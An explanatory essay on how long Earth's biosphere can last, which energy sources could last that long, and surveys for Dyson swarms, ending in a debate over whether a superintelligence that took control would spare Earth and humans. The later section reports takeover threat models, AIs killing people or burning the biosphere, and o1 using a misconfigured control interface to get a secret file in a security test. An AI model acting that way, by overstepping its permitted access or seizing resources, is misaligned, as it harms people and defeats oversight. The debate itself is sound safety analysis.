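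The factor is still in dispute. Schwartzman and Volk (2014), in *Habitability for Complex Life and the Development and Self-Limitations*, put it at roughly 100. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, cite experiments that suggest 2 to 10, but only for vascular plants (those with tissue that carries water, such as trees and grasses). Microbes and lichens would still be active on ground without such plants, so both figures may be right.

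The weathering equation that Graham and colleagues use allows a rough update of the 1989 estimate. If life speeds up weathering by a factor B, a lifeless planet has to warm until

B = e^(ΔT/Tₑ) × (C/C₀)^β,

where ΔT is the warming, C/C₀ is the increase in carbon dioxide, and Tₑ and β describe how strongly weathering responds to each. Recent data favour values near 31 °C for Tₑ and 0.41 for β. If each doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3 °C, losing a factor of 2 causes about 5 °C of warming, a factor of 10 about 18 °C and a factor of 100 about 36 °C. The values that researchers used in the 1990s give nearly the same answers, so most of the uncertainty lies in B.

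The historical record fits a thermostat of this kind. Retallack (2022), in *Biotic Enhancement of Weathering over the Past 3.7 Billion Years*, notes that the Sun has become 30 percent brighter over four billion years, yet Earth's water has neither frozen completely nor boiled away. Retallack measured nutrient loss in fossil soils and attributes the stability partly to organisms that became better at breaking down rock. But a single planet's history can't show what would have happened without these organisms.

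Without this cooling, the planet would warm slowly, because the 18 °C case requires air with nearly 2 percent carbon dioxide. Volcanoes would take more than 400,000 years to supply that much, even if none of it dissolved in the sea. Rotting plants would cause warming sooner. They hold around 450 billion tonnes of carbon, which could raise carbon dioxide by half and warm the planet by nearly 2 °C if it all reached the air.

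Volcanoes emit about 330 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If machines replaced natural weathering with crushed rock, they would need roughly half a billion tonnes of olivine, a common mineral, to absorb each year's emissions. That is less than 2 percent of the material that industry already moves.

### How long plants and oceans have left

The Sun brightens because its core grows denser as it burns hydrogen, which speeds up fusion. Haqq-Misra and Wolf use a standard formula for the sunlight reaching Earth t billion years from now, relative to today:

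S/S₀ = 1 / (1 − 0.38t/4.55).

Earth should receive 9 percent more sunlight in one billion years and 20 percent more in two. This could kill plants in two ways. If weathering responds strongly to warmth, it will keep the temperature steady but remove so much carbon dioxide that plants starve. If it responds weakly, carbon dioxide will stay plentiful but plants will overheat.

Haqq-Misra and Wolf ran 29 simulations with a three-dimensional climate model to explore both extremes. The last column of the table below gives the carbon dioxide level that would keep the Earth near its present average temperature of 15 °C.

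| Time from now | Extra sunlight | Average temperature with carbon dioxide at 400 ppm | Carbon dioxide needed to stay near 15 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion years | 4% | 23 °C | 135 ppm |
| 1 billion years | 9% | 28 °C | 34 ppm |
| 1.5 billion years | 14% | 36 °C | 6 ppm |
| 2 billion years | 20% | 75 °C | 0.45 ppm |

Estimates of when plants will die out have changed greatly. In 1982 Lovelock and Michael Whitfield gave them only 100 million years, assuming that they would starve below 150 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. In *The life span of the biosphere revisited*, Caldeira and Kasting (1992) pointed out that plants such as maize and sugar cane, which concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves, can live on less than 10 ppm. They raised the estimate to at least 900 million years, and over the next three decades most estimates fell between 500 million and 1.3 billion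 years.

Graham and colleagues extended the estimate of how long land plants will survive to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years. They found that a feedback protects plants if weathering responds only weakly to temperature. As plants run short of carbon dioxide, they grow less and their roots release less of it into the soil. This slows weathering, so carbon dioxide in the air stops falling and rises for a time. Plants then survive until heat kills them. Graham and colleagues set that limit at 65 °C because one grass that grows in hot ground stays healthy through weeks of ten hours a day at that temperature. The grass can do this only with the help of a fungus that carries a virus, so the limit is generous for forests.

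The longer lifespan also depends on the weathering data. With the least favourable values tested, plants starved after about 550 million years. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, added the weathering of seabed rock. This can shorten the lifespan, but they still think more than a billion years is likely. Haqq-Misra and Wolf's range is 1.35 to 1.87 billion years. The upper figure applies if carbon dioxide stays at today's level and plants survive up to 65 °C. If weathering removes the carbon dioxide instead, plants that need at least 10 ppm starve after 1.35 billion years. Plants like cacti, which recycle their own carbon dioxide, might survive on 1 ppm and last 1.84 billion years, though nobody has tested this properly.

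Earth may start to lose its oceans at about the same time. Different climate models put the start of water loss to space, or of a runaway greenhouse, between 1.1 and about 2.2 billion years from now. If the earliest date is right, plants will die with the oceans and the debate about starvation won't matter. The oceans could take another billion years or more to dry out completely.

Unlike plants, machines don't need carbon dioxide in the air, so they could remove nearly all of it and keep the planet at 15 °C for two billion years without any shade. This method would suit machines best, but it would starve plants. If machines did nothing, the air would reach 75 °C, leaving a margin of only 10 °C for cooling chips that must stay below 85 °C.

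Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention three remedies that could save both: shading the Earth, moving it to a wider orbit, and removing matter from the Sun so that it burns more slowly. Shading looks by far the easiest. Cancelling the 20 percent increase would take about 21 million square kilometres of shade, somewhat more than the area of Russia. If the panels were as heavy as those in the earlier estimate for Lovelock's sunshade, launching replacements would use about a third as much energy as people use now. Moving the Earth 10 percent farther from the Sun would take about 2.3 × 10³² joules. Over two billion years, that averages 3,700 terawatts, nearly 200 times present human use.

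### How long each source of energy would last

A civilisation that meant to last that long would also need an energy source that lasted as long. The table compares sources at today's rate of energy use, 19 terawatts, and at 10,000 terawatts, which is Type I on the Kardashev scale. Breeder reactors can split nearly all their uranium, whereas ordinary reactors use less than 1 percent.

| Source | At 19 terawatts | At 10,000 terawatts |
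|---|---|---|
| Known uranium deposits, ordinary reactors | 6 years | 4 days |
| Known uranium deposits, breeder reactors | 1,100 years | 2 years |
| Uranium in seawater, breeder reactors | 600,000 years | 1,100 years |
| Deuterium in seawater, fusion | 26 billion years | 50 million years |
| Sunlight | About 5 billion years | About 5 billion years |
| A small star | About 1 trillion years | About 1 trillion years |

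The calculation for uranium in seawater goes as follows. The oceans have a mass of 1.36 × 10²¹ kilograms and contain about 3.3 parts per billion of uranium, or 4.5 × 10¹² kilograms. Splitting one kilogram releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules, so

4.5 × 10¹² kg × 8 × 10¹³ J/kg ÷ 1.9 × 10¹³ W ≈ 1.9 × 10¹³ seconds,

which is 600,000 years. Ordinary rock would extend this a long way. A tonne of it typically contains about 13 grams of uranium and thorium, which hold as much energy as more than 30 tonnes of coal, although extracting them would be laborious.

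Deuterium would last 26 billion years at today's rate of energy use, longer than the Sun, but less than 2,000 years if use grew by 1 percent a year. Growing use can't make sunlight run out early, because the Sun emits it at a rate that doesn't depend on how much is used.

The Sun will swell into a red giant in about 5 billion years. Small stars last far longer because they burn their fuel so slowly. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, take the energy a star emits over its life to be proportional to its mass. A red dwarf with 0.16 of the Sun's mass and 0.0015 of its brightness should then shine for

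10 billion years × 0.16 ÷ 0.0015 ≈ 1.1 trillion years.

The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is a red dwarf of roughly this kind. A civilisation would have ample time to move there, even at the speed of Voyager 1, which would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance. Its machines would have to keep working, or keep replacing one another, for the whole journey.

### Saving energy for a colder universe

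Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation might do best to leave most of its energy unused for now, because computing will take less energy as the universe cools. According to Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature. Today the coldest place to send waste heat is the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, at 2.7 kelvins. As the universe expands, that temperature will fall to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins in 1.4 trillion years. Each joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Converting the Earth's mass into energy then would power more computing than converting the whole observable universe would now.

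So the civilisation would spread out, secure its matter and then "aestivate", the biological term for sleeping through a hot season. Sandberg and colleagues offered this as a possible reason why we see no aliens. The explanation works only if civilisations value computing above all, coordinate very well internally and can defend what they hold. Computers designed to run without erasing bits would avoid the energy use that erasure requires, but even they would have to erase some bits to correct errors.

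No civilisation could achieve the full 10³⁰-fold gain, because near the final temperature it would take 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. A version that Sandberg and colleagues call more realistic runs at 10⁻⁸ kelvins, which the background reaches in about 270 billion years, and would still gain a factor of about 300 million. This civilisation would own a supercluster of galaxies but use only 10 gigawatts, less than a fifth of what data centres use today.

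Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, think the argument goes wrong over where the waste goes. Erasing a bit means moving disorder (entropy) somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assume it has to go into the background radiation, but the present universe is full of things that could absorb it. If a civilisation has a hot object and a cold one, it can run an engine between them, use the work to erase bits and put the entropy into the cold object. It can continue until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

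(S_max − S) / (k ln 2),

where S is the entropy the objects have now, S_max is the most they could hold, and k is Boltzmann's constant. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula, so nothing is gained by waiting for it to fall.

Waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and had used up every difference in temperature within it. Until then, it has a reason to hurry, because stars and gas that nobody controls keep losing energy it could use. Bennett and colleagues admit that their own model is also simplified, and that a more realistic treatment of the expanding universe might overturn both sides' conclusions.

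The rebuttal is convincing about the present. Even if the original argument is right, waiting makes sense only for a civilisation that can turn matter directly into energy. A star radiates less than a thousandth of its mass during its life, so such a civilisation would lose almost none of its fuel by letting the stars burn. A civilisation that relied on fusion would lose most of its best fuel while it waited.

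### Looking for waste heat

A civilisation that used its energy now would be hard to hide. A Dyson swarm makes its star look dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared. Swarms around many of a galaxy's stars would have the same effect on the whole galaxy.

Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, examined about 100,000 galaxies in data from WISE, a NASA infrared satellite. None was turning more than 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared that they could be turning more than 50 percent into waste heat, but galaxies that form many stars also contain a lot of dust, which absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared.

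The latest survey in the series separates swarms from dust much better. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of 129 nearby galaxies, using their brightness at 24 wavelengths from ultraviolet to infrared. A swarm has to dim the starlight by as much as it adds in the infrared, and unlike dust, it doesn't redden the light from glowing gas. To test the method, the team added artificial swarms to the data 1,419 times, with the share of starlight they used ranging from zero to half. In galaxies that form few stars, the team could detect swarms that used only 4 to 5 percent of the starlight. They found no sign of a swarm in any of the 129 real galaxies.

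*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) covers many more galaxies, about 20,000, and puts the limit at 2 or 3 percent of starlight. Curtis and colleagues object that it left out every galaxy whose infrared colours resembled those of an active black hole or a burst of star formation, and that a galaxy full of swarms might look the same.

A search that finds no swarms still limits how common they can be. If a fraction f of galaxies had detectable swarms, the chance of finding none in N galaxies would be (1 − f)^N. That chance falls to 5 percent when f is about 3/N, which is 2.3 percent for 129 galaxies. Curtis and colleagues get a slightly higher limit, 2.6 percent, for swarms that use a quarter of the starlight, because their method would miss a few.

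### Seven candidates

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, looks for swarms around single stars in our galaxy. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) began with 5 million stars within about 1,000 light years. WISE had recorded some 320,000 of them at both of the long wavelengths where a swarm would stand out. The team compared these with 220,745 models of a star inside a partial swarm that covered at least a tenth of it and had a temperature between 100 and 700 kelvins. About 11,000 stars matched a model. After removing stars in dusty clouds, faint signals and blurred pairs, the team had seven candidates, labelled A to G, all red dwarfs.

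Within weeks, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources very close to candidates A, B and G. Red dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves, but distant galaxies often do. They suggested that dusty galaxies happened to lie behind the stars, and that WISE, whose images are blurred at long wavelengths, had merged the two. Sharper radio images later confirmed this for G. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) adds C as a likely case but reports no clear sign of a background galaxy near D, E or F.

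The James Webb Space Telescope then observed D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found a galaxy about one arcsecond (a 3,600th of a degree) from each star and no infrared excess from the stars themselves. Only F still lacks its own explanation. Archival checks found no problem with F, but that is weak evidence because D and E had passed the same checks.

Suazo and colleagues had expected few such alignments because they multiplied the chance of one by the number of stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that a star may have been in that group only because a galaxy behind it supplied the infrared light. If the chance applies to all 5 million stars instead, about 60 should have a galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds and about 6 within one. Other checks would have removed many of these stars, so these figures don't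 predict how many would remain. But a search that picks the seven strangest objects out of 5 million will tend to find rare coincidences.

If all seven are false alarms, fewer than about 7 stars in 10 million have a swarm the project could have detected, according to *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026).

### What the searches could not have seen

For a star like the Sun, the smallest swarm in the Hephaistos models would use 2 trillion times as much power as humanity does. A Type I civilisation would use one part in 38 billion of the Sun's output, and the surveys would not detect it. They therefore provide almost no evidence about machines that stay on one planet and within its heat budget.

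They could also miss a large civilisation that kept its computers cold. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, notes that past searches could detect heat only at about 100 to 600 kelvins. By Landauer's principle, a computer at 10 kelvins can erase 30 times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. Machines might therefore gather far from their star, where equipment stays that cold without refrigeration. Their radiators would have to be huge, about 425 square metres for each watt at 12 kelvins, and would glow at wavelengths between infrared and radio. Garrett thinks existing surveys of nearby stars could reveal a halo of such machines if it used about 10²⁰ watts, some 5 million times humanity's power use.

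Whether anyone would build one depends on whether energy or material is scarcer. Cold machines get the most computing from each joule, but hot machines close to the star get the most from each kilogram. The astronomer Jason Wright has argued that material would be the tighter limit, so waste heat would be warm and easier to find. Garrett replies that thin films made from comets would keep the material requirement manageable.

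### What the silence could mean

Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum suggested in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) that we see no galaxy-wide civilisations because exponential growth can't last. Civilisations might grow slowly, or grow fast and then collapse. Waste heat would be one limit on growth on a planet.

Leaving the planet would only delay the limit. A civilisation that already used all the Sun's power and increased its use by 1 percent a year would need the output of the whole Milky Way after about 2,400 years. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so no ship could reach most of its stars in time. Haqq-Misra and Baum are therefore right that exponential growth has to end.

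But a civilisation doesn't need exponential growth to fill a galaxy, as Wright and colleagues point out in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014). Even at Voyager's speed, a ship could cross the Milky Way in less than 2 billion years, and the galaxy is more than 10 billion years old. The hypothesis therefore explains the silence only if civilisations stop spreading altogether or collapse before they get far.

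Such an explanation would also have to apply to nearly all civilisations. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that if 99 percent of civilisations destroyed themselves, the rest could still fill the sky. Aestivation has the same weakness, since a single civilisation that didn't wait would be enough to undermine it. Several steps from chemistry to technology have very uncertain odds, and the 2018 paper concludes that once the calculation includes this uncertainty, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the observable universe.

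Silence can't choose among these explanations, because each of them predicts it. For two hypotheses A and B, the rule for updating on evidence is

P(A | silence) / P(B | silence) = [P(silence | A) / P(silence | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The chance of silence is 1 if we are alone, and close to 1 if civilisations exist but all stay small, compute in the cold or wait. The first ratio on the right is therefore about 1, and the searches barely change the odds between A and B. They do count against the idea that civilisations are common and usually build large, warm swarms. They don't show whether machines keep their biospheres, because a swarm would glow the same way with or without a living planet inside it.

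Other evidence might help distinguish between some of the explanations. A survey at the longer wavelengths that colder objects emit could find or rule out Garrett's haloes. A civilisation that grew quickly and collapsed would no longer give off heat, but its wreckage might have ground down into dust and drifted between the stars. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* proposes looking for such grains in a cubic metre of lunar soil.

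## Arguments about whether machines would spare a biosphere they do not need

Machines with their own factories, power stations and repair robots might have no practical use for forests or plankton. Whether they left the biosphere alone would then depend on their goals and on how much they would give up by doing so. People who expect machines to spare Earth often point out how little of the Sun's light reaches it.

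### Earth's share of the Sun

Sunlight spreads out over a sphere, and Earth intercepts a disc of it. If r is Earth's radius (6.37 × 10⁶ metres) and d is its distance from the Sun (1.496 × 10¹¹ metres), Earth's share is

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. A civilisation with a complete Dyson swarm could leave a gap for Earth and keep more than 99.9999999 percent of the Sun's output. On this reckoning, sparing Earth looks nearly free.

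A gap alone wouldn't be enough, though, because the swarm would radiate its waste heat outwards as infrared. At Earth's distance, that infrared would carry as much power as the sunlight coming through the gap, so the planet would receive about twice as much power as it does now. A simple energy balance gives a warming of roughly 50 K. Machines could prevent this by aiming their radiators elsewhere, or by placing a film near Earth that reflected infrared and let visible light through. The film would be tiny compared with the swarm, so sparing Earth would still take only a very small share of the machines' resources.

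Earth looks less negligible if machines are short of matter. *On Eating the Sun*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within 4 light years. Earth has about 1/333,000 of the Sun's mass, so its share of matter is thousands of times larger than its share of sunlight. Earth also makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets. The Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium, and machines that couldn't yet extract metals from it or the giant planets might not want to give up Earth's.

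Living matter itself is worth much less. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), recalls a rough estimate that burning a square metre of biosphere yields ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That is about right for land. But burning all the living matter on Earth would release only around 2 × 10²² joules, about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in 30 hours. Soares argues that an indifferent AI could take the Sun's energy and burn the biosphere too, as long as the fuel yielded more energy than it took to collect.

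### A small cost to an agent that doesn't care

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), argues that the size of the solar system would not keep Earth safe. Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77. Arnault would not give a stranger $77 merely because he could afford it, and he might spend it on something he wanted. Similarly, a superintelligence that placed no value on Earth would lose a little by letting sunlight reach it and would get nothing in return.

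Comparative advantage, the principle by which human labour might stay worth buying, doesn't guarantee that machines would leave Earth its sunlight in exchange for what it produces. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Trade cuts the work from 26 hours to 25 in the more productive country and from 50 hours to 45 in the other. Both countries keep their land and workers in this example, but the stronger one might gain more by seizing the weaker one's land. For machines to gain more from trade than from taking Earth's sunlight, Earth would have to produce more of what they valued than they could produce with the same sunlight. That is unlikely, since plants are poor solar collectors.

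The argument also depends on at least one superintelligence wanting nearly all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects developers to select for ambition. He argues that if an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He adds that a lazy AI might still build a more ambitious one to do its work.

His example of ambition is OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. During a security test, the server it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the server and had it print the secret file. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but weaker evidence of unlimited ambition, since the task was over once o1 had the file. An AI with an open-ended task, such as making as much money as possible, would have no point at which the task was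 finished.

Commenters on *The Sun is big* objected that Arnault does give to charity. One estimated the total at around $100 million. As a share of his wealth, that is more than a million times the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. But Arnault chose which causes to support, so the objection undermines the example without refuting the argument. Yudkowsky claims only that an agent's wealth does not protect those it doesn't care about. Several commenters accepted this but still expected AIs to spare humans for other reasons.

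### How much concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known of these reasons in a comment on Soares's post. He estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and many other things that bring them no profit. Even a faint preference for or against human survival would outweigh such a small gain. Christiano thinks minds form their preferences in messy ways, and sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would not care at all about the civilisation that created it.

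The word "faint" needs some care. Suppose an AI values a living Earth at V and everything it could do with its resources at U, and that sparing Earth costs a share c of those resources. If value rises in proportion to resources, it spares Earth only when

V > cU.

Acquiring a billion more stars would make c a billion times smaller and U a billion times larger, so the test would be just as hard to pass. A larger universe makes it easier only if extra resources matter less to an AI that already has a lot. If U grew with the logarithm of resources, for example, giving up a tiny share c would reduce U by about c, so an AI with more resources would lose less by sparing the same planet. People generally behave more like this, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would. A commenter on *The Sun is big* argues that an AI might prefer a world with more happy humans, all else equal, and still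 not care enough to spend resources on their air and food.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agrees with Christiano. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates a chance of about 70 percent that an AI in control would have some slight motive to keep humans alive and that this motive would be enough. He still expects about half of all people to die after a takeover, and he calls the notes low-effort and very speculative.

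Trade with someone other than humans could also give an AI a motive. Aliens it met later might reward it for having kept its creators alive. Greenblatt also considers "acausal" trade, in which parties that can never meet cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay add that an AI that killed its makers might look untrustworthy to other AIs, and that people would fight back. These considerations protect humans more than other species. Forests can't bargain or retaliate, so trade would protect them only if a trading partner cared about them.

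Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about living things, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He also suspects that an AI that did care might care about improved copies of living things rather than the originals. Humans who set out to preserve nature, for example, might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals, which would change nature profoundly. An AI's concern for living things would therefore have to include a wish to leave them roughly as they are.

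Christiano and Greenblatt argue more convincingly about how few of an AI's resources sparing the Earth would take, but Yudkowsky is right that this doesn't help unless the AI has a motive to spare it. They mainly disagree about the motives of minds that nobody has built. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that humans might survive but still think it overwhelmingly more likely that an AI would consume the Earth.

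### Why the price is higher early on

A mature civilisation could spare Earth by leaving a gap in its swarm. A young one would have all its factories, mines and power stations here, and almost any way of protecting the planet would slow its growth. By Binder's figures for existing technology, an economy could double every seven months on its present energy sources, or every 17 months on solar electricity. After 17 months, a country that protected the climate would have doubled its economy, while a rival that burned whatever it could would have expanded its economy more than fivefold.

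If one AI had no rivals, the delay would hardly matter in the long run. The universe's expansion has already put galaxies more than about 16.5 billion light years away beyond the reach of anything leaving now, and that limit moves inwards by about one light year every year. The volume within reach therefore shrinks each year by

3 / 16.5 billion,

or one part in 5.5 billion. Greenblatt guesses that keeping humans alive would delay industrial expansion by less than a month, which at this rate would cost about one part in 66 billion. Preserving Earth would take longer, but he thinks it would probably still cost less than a billionth. For that price, an AI could afford a delay of more than five years.

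With rivals, the calculation changes completely. If an economy doubles in a time T and one side waits for a time D, the other side's lead is

2^(D/T) − 1.

| Doubling time | Lead after a 2-day delay | After a week | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.4% | 1.3% | 6% |
| 3 months | 1.5% | 5.5% | 26% |
| 16 days | 9% | 35% | 270% |

Suppose two equal powers double in size every year, and one pauses for 30 days to protect the biosphere. If they later divide the solar system in proportion to their size, the one that paused gets 48.6 percent instead of 50. The lost 1.4 percent is about 30 million times the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. In a war, the power that paused might lose the rest of its share too. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a lead of a few days doesn't add to the total resources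 society can reach but may decide who gets them. If both sides accepted the same delay, neither would lose any of its share, so the loss depends on whether they could make and enforce an agreement.

The delay could also be short. Solar panels on the driest fifth of the land could supply 1,200 terawatts. With a tenth of that power, perfectly efficient launchers could lift a billion tonnes clear of Earth's gravity in about six days. Real launchers would need several times as long, and the machines would still have to turn the cargo into a working industry in space. But machines that began moving off Earth early, as Shulman expects a rich society to do with its computing, might never need the other four-fifths of the land.

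*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another LessWrong post, similarly distinguishes the early period from the later one. It argues that humanity would probably survive on fairly meagre resources if AIs cared even slightly about its welfare. It places the remaining risk of extinction in the transition, when an AI that meant to be generous later might first destroy what it wanted to save.

### Life as a source of information

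Living things might be worth keeping to study, as well as to serve as a backup. Evolution has tested molecules and bodies for nearly 4 billion years, and no other biosphere is known. A superintelligence that expected to meet aliens might want to know how life and intelligence arise. In the comments on Soares's post, Shulman counts scientific value among the weak reasons that could matter when sparing the biosphere would take so few resources.

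An AI curious about life on Earth might find records almost as useful as a living biosphere. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI interested in its own history could store human brains, or a digital file of how their atoms were arranged. They also doubt that humans would be the most interesting thing it could make from the same matter and energy. A commenter on *The Sun is big* imagines a future AI that prefers simulations to a real Earth for its research, because it could run them with few resources and restart them from whichever date interested it most.

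Storing one genome from each of 9 million species would take about 2 petabytes, or roughly a hundred large hard drives, if each genome had a billion letters and took up 250 megabytes. But a genome doesn't record which fungi a tree lives with or how a whale learns its songs. Scientists have not yet described most species, and a simulation can't include what nobody has observed. A patient AI would therefore have good reason to finish surveying the biosphere before doing anything irreversible. After that, it would probably learn less from each further year of observation.

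A small reserve would keep some of what records miss. Ecologists have a rule of thumb that the number of species in a region rises with roughly the fourth root of its area. Keeping 1 percent of the land would then preserve

0.01^¼ ≈ 0.32,

or about a third of the species. A well-chosen set of separate sites might do better, though animals that need large territories would do worse. The information argument therefore gives machines a reason to keep samples and perhaps a few parks, but only a temporary reason to keep the whole biosphere.

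### People, some species, or a working biosphere

Much of this debate is about human survival, which would take far fewer resources than preserving a living planet. Yudkowsky notes that 800 gigawatts would power every human body, at 100 watts each. The table compares this with a sealed reserve covering 1 percent of the land, about the size of Mongolia, lit at natural intensity.

| What machines keep | Continuous supply | Share of the Sun's output |
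|---|---|---|
| 8 billion human bodies | 0.8 terawatts of food energy | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| A sealed reserve for some species | 270 terawatts of light | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| A working biosphere | 173,000 terawatts of sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The first two figures leave out the shelters and the losses in producing food and light. Even so, a working biosphere needs about 200,000 times as much energy as the people in it. To preserve it, machines would also have to limit their waste heat across the whole planet. Greenblatt therefore warns that an AI with only a slight wish to keep humans alive might destroy the biosphere and house them in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, for perhaps a trillionth of its resources.

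Unlike forests, people could threaten the machines that spared them. Soares argues that humanity, having built one superintelligence, could build another, and that killing everyone might be easier than guarding against this. Shulman replies that a mature AI society could assign several superintelligent police to each human for about as much power as the human's own body uses. A weaker AI, early in a takeover, could not count on having such police, so it might kill the people and leave the forests standing, at least until it wanted the land.
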